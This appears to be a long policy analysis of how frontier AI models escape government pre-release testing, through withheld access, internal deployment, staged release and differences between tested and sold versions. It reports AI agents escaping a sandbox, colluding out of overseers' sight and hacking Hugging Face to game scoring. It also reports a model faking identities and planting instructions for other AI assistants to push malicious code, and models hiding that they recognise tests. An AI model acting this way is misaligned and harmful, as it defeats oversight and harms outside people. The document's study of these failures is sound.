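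The Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic," and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. Privately, officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, which only unnamed sources had previously confirmed.

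Anthropic still allowed some European testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that same month after lengthy negotiations, but it did not have Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, predicted that more American models would be withheld as the US government came to treat the country's lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI.

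### The White House request

On September 24 Politico reported a possible explanation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior administration official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers are American and that reviewing first "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

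Politico had two sources, the senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. None of the three was named, and nobody has published the request. It very probably happened, though, because the American official was defending the policy rather than leaking it to embarrass anyone, and the British confirmation came from the government that stood to lose by it. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not respond.

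The request's connection to Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and the policy would explain the decision if it covered "every new frontier model." But the reports do not give the date of the request, so it may have come after September 1. The policy also seems inconsistent with the test of GPT-6 Astra. American testers may have finished with Astra before AISI received it, which would be consistent with the request, or the policy may have been newer or less uniform than the official suggested.

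No report suggests that the September request had any legal force, unlike Lutnick's June letter, which imposed a licence requirement. In July a White House official had told Quartz (2026) that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." Quartz contrasted this statement with the release of GPT-5.6, when officials pressed OpenAI to delay and the company accepted a government-curated list of early users.

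A company in Anthropic's position might reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. The Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's main products offline in June with a letter. Chatham House reports that the company was also fighting the Department of War in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk" to national security. If Anthropic complied with the September request, it did so voluntarily in the sense that refusing would have broken no law, but refusing could have had very serious consequences. OpenAI was in less conflict with the administration but had faced the same kind of pressure over GPT-5.6.

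Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects these models to the request and says Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The evidence for this is thin, because Kelly relies on Politico's report and neither company confirmed that it had kept these models from AISI. It is unknown whether AISI saw them before release.

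### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped the request within weeks. Reuters, in a summary of that report published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), wrote that developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The reversal therefore has weaker support than the original request, which a second outlet confirmed.

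If the report is right, the change removed an obstacle but did not require anyone to submit a model. That does not establish that AISI received Mythos 5.1 or got earlier access to the next releases. AISI did continue testing newer models in some form. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its October account of the July incident, it reported that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when it replayed the scenario. Those models may already have been on sale, so the work doesn't show that pre-release testing had resumed.

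### When testers lack capacity

A model can also go untested because testers lack the staff, computing power or time. This may have contributed to the trouble in 2024, when the institute was only a few months old and developers were still asking what its tests involved. It is an unlikely explanation for Mythos 5.1, because AISI had tested the model's predecessor in July and was able to examine GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

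Limited American capacity could reduce the time available for British testing if the US government insists on going first. CAISI is much smaller than AISI. Other US agencies can help with reviews, but under the September request AISI would have had to wait for all of them to finish. Suppose a developer sets aside 30 days for government testing before it releases a model to anyone. If the American review takes 25 days, AISI has five left, whereas METR needed ten working days for a preliminary assessment. If the review takes the full 30, AISI gets no time, even though neither the developer nor the White House has refused it access.

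How Britain can get access to a withheld model depends on why it was withheld. More staff would help an overstretched institute, but they would not have brought AISI any closer to testing Mythos 5.1 in September. If Anthropic made the decision alone, the British government could try to change it with contracts or a legal duty. If Anthropic was following the US government's wishes, Britain also had to persuade the White House, as it apparently did by October. In June, Anthropic could not have given AISI access without an American licence, even if it had wanted to.

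## Use and release outside the reach of a test

A developer can submit every model it launches to government testers and still use untested models for important work. Pre-deployment evaluation is tied to a release, but a model may be in use for weeks or months before then, and some models are never released.

### Use inside the company

Frontier developers use new models for their own research, programming and operations before releasing them to customers, a practice called internal deployment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before public deployment, which reveals little about how a company uses and supervises its models internally. Executive Order 14409 has the same limit, because its access window is counted back from the release to trusted partners,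 not from the start of internal use.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model, shows how long this stage can last. According to Anthropic's system card, early signs in training worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, its first such review. Staff began using the model on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on April 7, and released the model only to a small number of partners. If the executive order had existed then and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days before release, officials would have received the model on March 8, after 12 days of staff use.

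A test in March might also have missed the worst behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reviewed Anthropic's documents in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It found that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use after the 24-hour review. Some problems appear only when a model works for a long time on real systems, which a short test can't easily reproduce. This is also the best reason for a developer to use a model internally before submitting it.

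Outsiders can see almost none of this as it happens. They know the Mythos dates because Anthropic later published them. A partial exception is a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside their companies. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment," a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This conclusion concerns what the agents could have done, and the assessment covered only one month at companies that chose to take part.

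### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model did serious harm outside the company. While OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities, agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents began getting around the controls on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on July 21.

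A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale on July 9, also took part, accounting for roughly 5% of the activity according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation. CAISI had tested GPT-5.6 before its general launch. The prototype had no launch date, so an agreement to test models before launch would not have covered it.

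METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could fool the scoring system, and stealing the answers was less important.

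Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of July 7 to 13. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable." Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR wrote that it had disclosed any redaction important to its conclusions.

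METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions in drafting the report. It stands by its conclusions, but this admission is unusually direct evidence that evaluators who depend on a company's invitation feel pressure to keep the company willing to invite them.

A government test of the prototype might well have failed to prevent the break-in. Testers would probably have found that the prototype was very good at hacking, but OpenAI was already measuring that. The attack also depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's containment, which a tester working through an external interface would not normally examine. Someone watching the company's internal use of its models would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message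 boards during training since May, and OpenAI accepts that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules for internal use. According to its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, and a period of restricted use after those tests. Its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the model's work. These precautions address the right problem, but OpenAI designed them and can change them.

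The public learned of this incident partly because it had a victim outside the company. If the agents had attacked only their developer's computers, outsiders might never have heard about it. Axios reported that the White House's August framework for testing has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release.

### Release to chosen customers or countries

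Developers increasingly offer their most capable models to selected organisations first. If a developer has promised only to allow testing before public release, it can let those customers use a model for months without breaking its promise.

The US order handles this better than a promise tied to public launch, because its window comes before the release to partners. But Axios reported in August that it was unclear who counts as a partner, including whether any foreign government would qualify, which makes the window hard to apply. A developer might argue that a few paying customers in a private trial are not "trusted partners". The order also gives no date to count back from when a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public.

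Releasing a model only in some countries creates a similar gap for testers elsewhere. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so there was no British launch before which AISI could test it. But a model that finds flaws in widely used software affects Britain even if all the model's users are abroad.

The government itself wanted a staged release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that officials had asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners. It described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI announced the restriction the next day and launched the model publicly 13 days later. In between, according to Axios, CAISI tested the model further and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer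 questions. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it should not become "the long-term default."

There is a good case that staged release makes people safer. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that in about a month of tests the model found "thousands" of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. At the time, 99% of them had not been addressed, though Anthropic had not said how many it had confirmed. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD and could have let an attacker crash servers remotely. OpenBSD's developers have now fixed it. Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, which allowed them to start on repairs. If it had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have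 started looking for such flaws on the same day as defenders.

The same argument counts against a long government review before the partner stage. A 30-day review can delay defenders' access by 30 days, which is dangerous if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Testing during the partner stage would avoid that delay, but partners would use the model before anyone in government had reported on it. That seems reasonable when the main danger is misuse by customers, since a developer can choose its first customers carefully. This arrangement offers less protection against a model that misbehaves without any customer's involvement, as the OpenAI prototype did.

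Staged releases are fairly easy to notice because companies usually announce them. Outsiders have a harder time learning which organisations have access and what they use the model for.

### Updates that a developer calls minor

An agreement to test new models requires someone to decide which models count as new. One source told Axios that the White House framework in effect relies on companies to know when they are making a new frontier model. Officials did not let people at the August meeting photograph the final document, so the companies have been working largely from memory.

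Developers revise their models often, and a full government review of every small correction would overwhelm the testers and delay useful repairs, including security fixes. Developers therefore have a sensible reason not to submit every version, but it is hard to decide when a series of small changes adds up to a large one.

Suppose a rule requires a new test whenever a model improves by 10% on some measure, and a developer releases five updates, each 8% better than the last. If the rule compares each update with the previous release, none needs a test, although the fifth is about 47% better than the model the government tested (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47). If the rule compares each update with the last tested model, the second needs a test because it is about 17% better (1.08² ≈ 1.17).

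Anthropic's safety policy uses the safer comparison, with the models covered in its last Risk Report. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the risks. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and this rule does not require a government test.

Products that reuse an existing model are harder to classify. In September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", agents that run continuously and are powered by Astra. A rule about new models might not cover dots, because Astra is not new. But an agent that is always running has more opportunities to act unsupervised than a chatbot that waits for a question. An appendix may be adequate for reporting on such a product, and it does not mean that OpenAI avoided testing it.

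No developer is publicly known to have called a model a minor update to avoid a government test. If one did, outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing after the release, because they could run the same benchmarks on the old and new versions. Version numbers are a poor guide to changes in capability. For example, Mythos 5.1 sounds like a small revision of Mythos 5, but it set a new high for Anthropic's models in cyber capability.

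### Models below the threshold or outside the tested domains

The US order's threshold covers only "advanced cyber capabilities," and progress in hacking is a poor guide to progress in biology. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives results from two outside evaluators. Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking and security challenges set by Irregular, a security company, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On one of SecureBio's biology tests, Astra scored 57.8%, the highest SecureBio had seen, but on another it scored 61.6%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%.

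A future model could be much better at biology but little better at hacking, and so fall outside the order. CAISI could still test it under its separate agreement with the developer, which is not limited to cyber capabilities, but only if the developer submitted the model.

The unpublished framework may cover more than the order. According to Axios, it requires a covered model to have "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks," and Axios's sources said neither part is clearly defined. Officials could read national security risks to include biological weapons, while a developer could reasonably cite the order to disagree.

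If officials take the phrase "state-of-the-art" literally, the framework could also miss dangerous models that are no longer among the best. Suppose one company's model is dangerously good at hacking in January, and a second company's model matches it in September, by which time the best models are much better. The second model would not count as state of the art, though it may have weaker safeguards than the first. People familiar with the framework told Axios that it would probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

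Thresholds are still useful because governments have few testers, and testing every model would leave less time for the most dangerous ones. Starting with cyber capabilities also makes sense for a process led by the NSA, which has specialist knowledge of them.

Outsiders can't check how officials apply the threshold, because the benchmark is classified and the White House had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). If a developer releases a model without mentioning a government review, the public can't tell whether officials judged it below the threshold or never saw it.

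### Submission too late to matter

A developer that has promised testing before release can keep its promise by handing over a model two days before launch. The testers may then find a serious problem only after customers have started using the product.

A developer may release a model within days of receiving test results, even when testers have had several weeks with it. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. Six days is probably too short to retrain a model and test it again, though a developer could still postpone the launch or adjust a filter.

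A developer can have a good reason to submit a model late, because results from an early checkpoint might not apply to the finished product. At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release, Axios reported. A developer could submit an early checkpoint for most of the testing and the final version for a shorter check, but this would require more work from both sides.

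The public usually learns when a model is released but not when testers received it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that by early August OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. On September 2, the day before the launch, Sam Altman called the government's voluntary review a "productive process," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Officials therefore probably had plenty of warning, but these statements don't establish how long they had the model itself.

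### A hypothetical timeline

In the following example, the developer of an imaginary model cooperates fully with the US order and offers the maximum 30 days of access. "Untested use" means use by anyone before government testers report their findings.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Untested use so far |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Training produces the first usable checkpoint | None |
| January 11 | After an internal safety review, staff start using the model for programming and research | Begins |
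| March 1 | Government testers receive a near-final version | 49 days |
| March 24 | Testers report their findings | 72 days |
| March 31 | The developer releases the model to trusted partners | 72 days |
| April 28 | The developer launches the model publicly | 72 days |

The developer's staff use the model for seven weeks before the government receives it. They should use it less during the March review, because the framework would, according to Axios, limit employees' access and require detailed logs of who uses the model. The findings arrive a week before the partner release and five weeks before the public launch, which leaves some time for repairs. However, they cover the March version and may be of little use for judging how earlier versions behaved in January and February.

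Now suppose the developer submits the model on March 28, three days before it goes to partners. If testing again takes 23 days, the findings arrive on April 20. By then the model has had 99 days of untested use, including 20 days with partners. The public launch is eight days away, so if a flaw takes two weeks to fix, the developer must postpone the launch or release the model with the flaw.

If the model instead has alarming biology skills but falls below the cyber threshold, the order does not provide for any access. Unless the developer submits it to CAISI or AISI under a separate agreement, the model will have been in use for 107 days without being tested by the time it launches publicly.

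## How a tested model differs from the product people use

A developer can submit the right model in good time and still give testers something quite different from what its customers will use. Testers often ask for a different version themselves, and sometimes the product changes after the test ends. Even when nobody has chosen a version to improve the results, a reader who doesn't know which version the testers used can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate score.

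### The layers of a deployed system

Any part of an AI system, from the model's weights to the filters around them, can differ between the tested version and the product, and each difference can cause the test to overstate or understate the product's risks.

| Layer | How a test can understate the product's risk | How a test can overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The product uses a later and more capable copy of the weights | The tested copy has a dangerous habit that the released copy lacks |
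| Later training | Training after the test adds skills, such as better use of tools | Training after the test teaches the model to refuse more harmful requests |
| System instructions (standing text that precedes the user's request) | The test includes cautious instructions that business customers can replace | The test omits instructions that curb bad behaviour in the product |
| Safeguards | The test has stricter filters than the product | The testers have the filters switched off |
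| Tools | The product can browse the web or run code, and the tested version can't | The test allows open internet access that the product restricts |
| Reasoning budget (how much text the model may generate while it works) | Users can pay for longer work than the testers allowed | The test uses a maximum setting that few users choose |
| Routing (the choice of which model answers a request) | The test mostly reaches a weaker model | The test reaches only the strongest model |
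| Updates after launch | An update adds a skill or weakens a filter | An update repairs a flaw that the testers found |

Test results can differ greatly between checkpoints of the same model. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April 2026 completed a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, luck could explain that change. But the newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulated network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Anyone relying on the April result in May would have underestimated the capabilities of Anthropic's newer checkpoint.

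System instructions can hide a weakness without removing it. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports child-safety problems that it largely addressed by changing the instructions on claude.ai, its chat website, while it worked on training later models to correct the problems. Testers who use the model without system instructions would find problems that claude.ai users rarely encounter. If they test only claude.ai, they would miss problems that could reappear when another company builds a product on the same model with its own instructions.

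AISI's April test also shows why the reasoning budget matters. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and its performance was still improving at that limit, according to a summary of the test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). An attacker willing to pay for more tokens might do better than AISI's score suggests. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. Nobody knows whether the test understated or overstated the risk overall.

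Suppose a product routes 90% of requests to a small model that completes 5% of harmful tasks, and the other 10% to a large model that completes 60%. A tester who sends ordinary requests will measure an average completion rate of 10.5%. An attacker who works out how to phrase requests so that they always reach the large model will succeed 60% of the time.

### Testing with and without safeguards

CAISI often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. NIST explains that this allows thorough evaluation of capabilities and risks related to national security. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on how often customers may use a product can stop testers from running enough trials to get a reliable result.

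AISI works in the same way. As a trusted partner, it can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking. Anthropic calls this standard practice for cyber evaluations.

Testing a model without its safeguards measures what the weights can do. This is relevant if someone steals the weights, an attacker finds a jailbreak that defeats every filter, or the developer's own staff use the model without filters. A test of the finished product measures what users can get from it, which is more relevant to the harm ordinary customers could do.

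Suppose a model without safeguards completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks, and the product's safeguards stop 95% of those successes. Users of the product can then complete 3% of the tasks (60% × 5%). If an update lowers the share stopped to 80%, users can complete 12%, four times as many, but a tester who repeats the test without safeguards will still get 60%.

| Case | Tasks completed without safeguards | Share of those that safeguards stop | Tasks users can complete |
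|---|---|---|---|
| Product at launch | 60% | 95% | 3% |
| After an update weakens the safeguards | 60% | 80% | 12% |
| A more capable model with the original safeguards | 90% | 95% | 4.5% |
| A weak model with no safeguards | 3% | 0% | 3% |

A product test, by contrast, can miss changes in the model's underlying ability. When that ability rises from 60% to 90%, the result for users rises only from 3% to 4.5%, which a tester might dismiss as noise. Users get exactly the same result in the first and last cases, although stealing the weights would be a disaster in the first and nearly pointless in the last.

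The 3% figure also assumes that users try each task once. If an attacker makes ten attempts, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the attacker will succeed on about 40% of the tasks the model can do, or 24% of the whole set. With the weakened safeguards, ten attempts would succeed on about 54% of the whole set. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that bans suspicious accounts may stop the attacker after two or three. A good product test should therefore include monitoring and bans as well as filters.

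### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic still sells one underlying model as two products. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as having none of Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

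A capability test of the shared weights applies to both products. Anthropic relied on this with the earlier pair when it applied results on Mythos 5's resistance to malicious attacks "by extension" to Fable 5. A test of Fable's filters doesn't apply to Mythos, because Mythos customers don't face those filters. The public's protection therefore depends mainly on Anthropic choosing those customers well and noticing any misuse. If the figures in the illustration applied to this pair, a Fable user could complete 3% of the harmful tasks and a Mythos user up to 60%.

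A test without safeguards can also resemble the product some customers use. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test in July, AISI said that its test conditions did not reflect how developers make frontier models available to the public. That was true of Fable 5, which has built-in classifiers. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited organisations get Mythos 5 without those classifiers. In this respect, AISI's version was close to what those customers had, though they would not normally give the model a difficult hacking exercise with open internet access.

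By November, Anthropic had expanded the programmes through which organisations apply to use Mythos. The result of testing the model without safeguards becomes relevant to more people with each new customer, even if the model doesn't change.

### Whether to test the most capable version

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that AI companies should run safety tests on the most capable versions of their models, including versions fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) for a dangerous task. A company worried about biological weapons would train a copy of its model to do well on relevant biology problems, then measure what that copy could do. This goes beyond testing a helpful-only version, which stops refusing requests but gains no new skill.

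The case for testing a fine-tuned version of a model depends on who might get hold of the model. Anyone who stole the weights could fine-tune them, as could anyone who downloaded them if the developer published them. Some developers also let customers pay to fine-tune a model. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release if it completes 50% of a set of harmful tasks. The ordinary version completes 20% and a fine-tuned version completes 55%. A company that tests only the ordinary version will conclude that it has a wide margin of safety, even though a competent thief could push the model past the 50% limit with a little extra training. Testing the fine-tuned version also gives some warning of what the next model may do without special training.

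One objection to fine-tuning models for testing is the work involved, since each type of danger needs its own training data and specialists. Poor fine-tuning could also give testers a falsely low score. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack the staff even to give outside evaluators safe access, let alone build special versions for them.

Others object that such tests exaggerate the danger. Most customers have neither the weights nor the data to do what the testers did, so a company that treated 55% as the risk from its product might needlessly withhold something useful. This is an objection to misreading the result. A company could publish scores for both the fine-tuned version and the product, and explain who could achieve each.

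Access to a dangerous version of a model also creates risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that leaked information about how to get past safeguards would help attackers. They think developers can probably manage these risks with the kinds of technical and legal controls other industries use. But AISI's July incident suggests that good intentions aren't enough, because its testers were trying to measure hacking safely and the model still reached people outside the test.

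A company can also always train a little longer or collect better data, so "the most capable version" needs a limit, such as the effort a well-funded criminal group could make. With such a limit, Adler's proposal seems right for models that customers can fine-tune or whose weights the developer will publish. It is less pressing for a closely guarded model, where the importance of the fine-tuned score depends on the chance of theft.

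### Changes after launch

Safeguard test results can go out of date faster than capability results. If the weights stay the same, a capability result remains a fair guide to what the model can do, although people may discover better ways to use it. A safeguard result can become outdated overnight if the developer loosens a filter. Developers may do this because the filter also blocks legitimate work by security researchers and biologists, and they may not notice at first that the change also helps attackers.

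Testers do not always have to start again after an update. In the illustration, the underlying model still completes 60% of the tasks, so testers only need to remeasure how many of those successes the safeguards stop. New tools or a different reasoning budget would require more retesting, because they may change what the model can do.

Even a price cut can matter, because an attacker with a fixed budget can then buy more work from the same model behind the same filters. At Fable 5.2's listed prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed in April would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on the mix. If the developer halved those prices, the same money would buy twice as many tokens.

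Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the version they tested even after the developer replaces it. Otherwise, a second team that gets a different score can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the model changed. CAISI's agreements provide for testing after release, but this doesn't guarantee access to older versions.

Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's staff had begun using it. IST concludes that the main controls on models should come after pre-release testing, through staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to continue, though it accepts that such testing is necessary. These later controls would catch many changes that a single test misses, but they would also leave more of the work to the developer, which is usually the only party able to monitor a product in use.

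### When a model recognises a test

A tested model can behave differently from the product even when the two are identical in every layer, because some models can detect when they are being tested. AISI distinguishes two versions of this problem, which distort results in opposite directions.

A test may overstate the risk if the model concludes that its surroundings are simulated, because it might then do things it would avoid if it took the people and computers to be real. If the model instead concludes that its behaviour is being checked, it may behave better than usual, and the test will understate the risk. Both problems mainly affect tests of what a model is inclined to do. A model can't solve a hacking challenge by behaving well, though it could in principle perform below its ability.

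Testers usually read a model's written reasoning to see whether it has recognised that it is being tested, but this misses some cases. During behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity showed that in about 29% of transcripts it suspected a test but wrote nothing about it, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

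The AI Security Institute tested pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 for willingness to sabotage safety research. Neither model began sabotage unprompted. The institute called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had recognised they were being tested.

### The July incident and AISI's October study

In July 2026 the model Mythos 5 mistakenly treated real people as part of a test. AISI was asking models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had given them internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. In nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

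In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. After failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, it had searched for related software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It invented identities to press for approval and hid instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the activity on July 28 because data was leaving its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour.

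The test was partly to blame. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that errors in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. However, Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if AISI had invented them. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the belief that these people weren't real explained the attack. They restarted the run from just before the model submitted its malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that it relied on to continue. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Another AI system simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet this time.

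After about four clarifications, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack, it usually said, correctly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. It usually stopped only when they added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would therefore have scored better for judgement on a test made up of questions than its behaviour justified.

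The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. When asked about this directly, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. Every invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

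They then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, with cyber classifiers off and reasoning budgets at or near the maximum. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
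| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. The results also show that AISI, which did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, had obtained it by late October.

Anthropic and AISI differ on why the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to one run in 300 for its successor. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says it can't confidently credit better alignment, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise that the scenarios were tests. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. Both explanations could be partly right.

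The reasons the models gave for not completing attacks fit Anthropic's account, but they are weak evidence for it. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. A model that detected that its behaviour was being checked might well write the same thing.

Mythos 5.1 did worse in the replay of the July incident, where it often continued the attack even though it said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models compared that never did this. Mythos 5.1 may have done worse because the replay started with the attack already under way, whereas the new scenarios left each model to decide whether to begin one. Even so, its near-perfect score in the 100 scenarios is not a reliable guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

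GPT-6 Astra's 32% result could instead be too high, because the model might have been more careful on the real internet. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described the responses it was getting as fabricated. AISI answers that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed. AISI had also tested Astra for this behaviour before its release, again with the classifiers off, to see what the model would attempt if nothing intervened (UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)).

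AISI now advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrongly said this in July. OpenAI has also found such reasoning in 0.76% of its models' internal work, where the tasks were real. A model that mistakes real targets for fictional ones may also be harder to catch, because a monitor that reads its reasoning will find an innocent explanation.

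AISI is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which may clarify why Mythos 5 acted as it did but can't establish why later models did better. Researchers could test the two explanations by running the same model in scenarios that differ only in how easily it can recognise them as tests, or by comparing its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. Anthropic is better placed than AISI to do either, because it knows how it trained the models and can monitor its own staff's use of them.

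## Versions picked or tuned for a test, and how a swap can be detected

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it without its developer planning it. A developer can also improve a result deliberately, by trying several versions and submitting the one that scores best, or by building one version for the test and giving customers another.

### How picking the best score flatters a model

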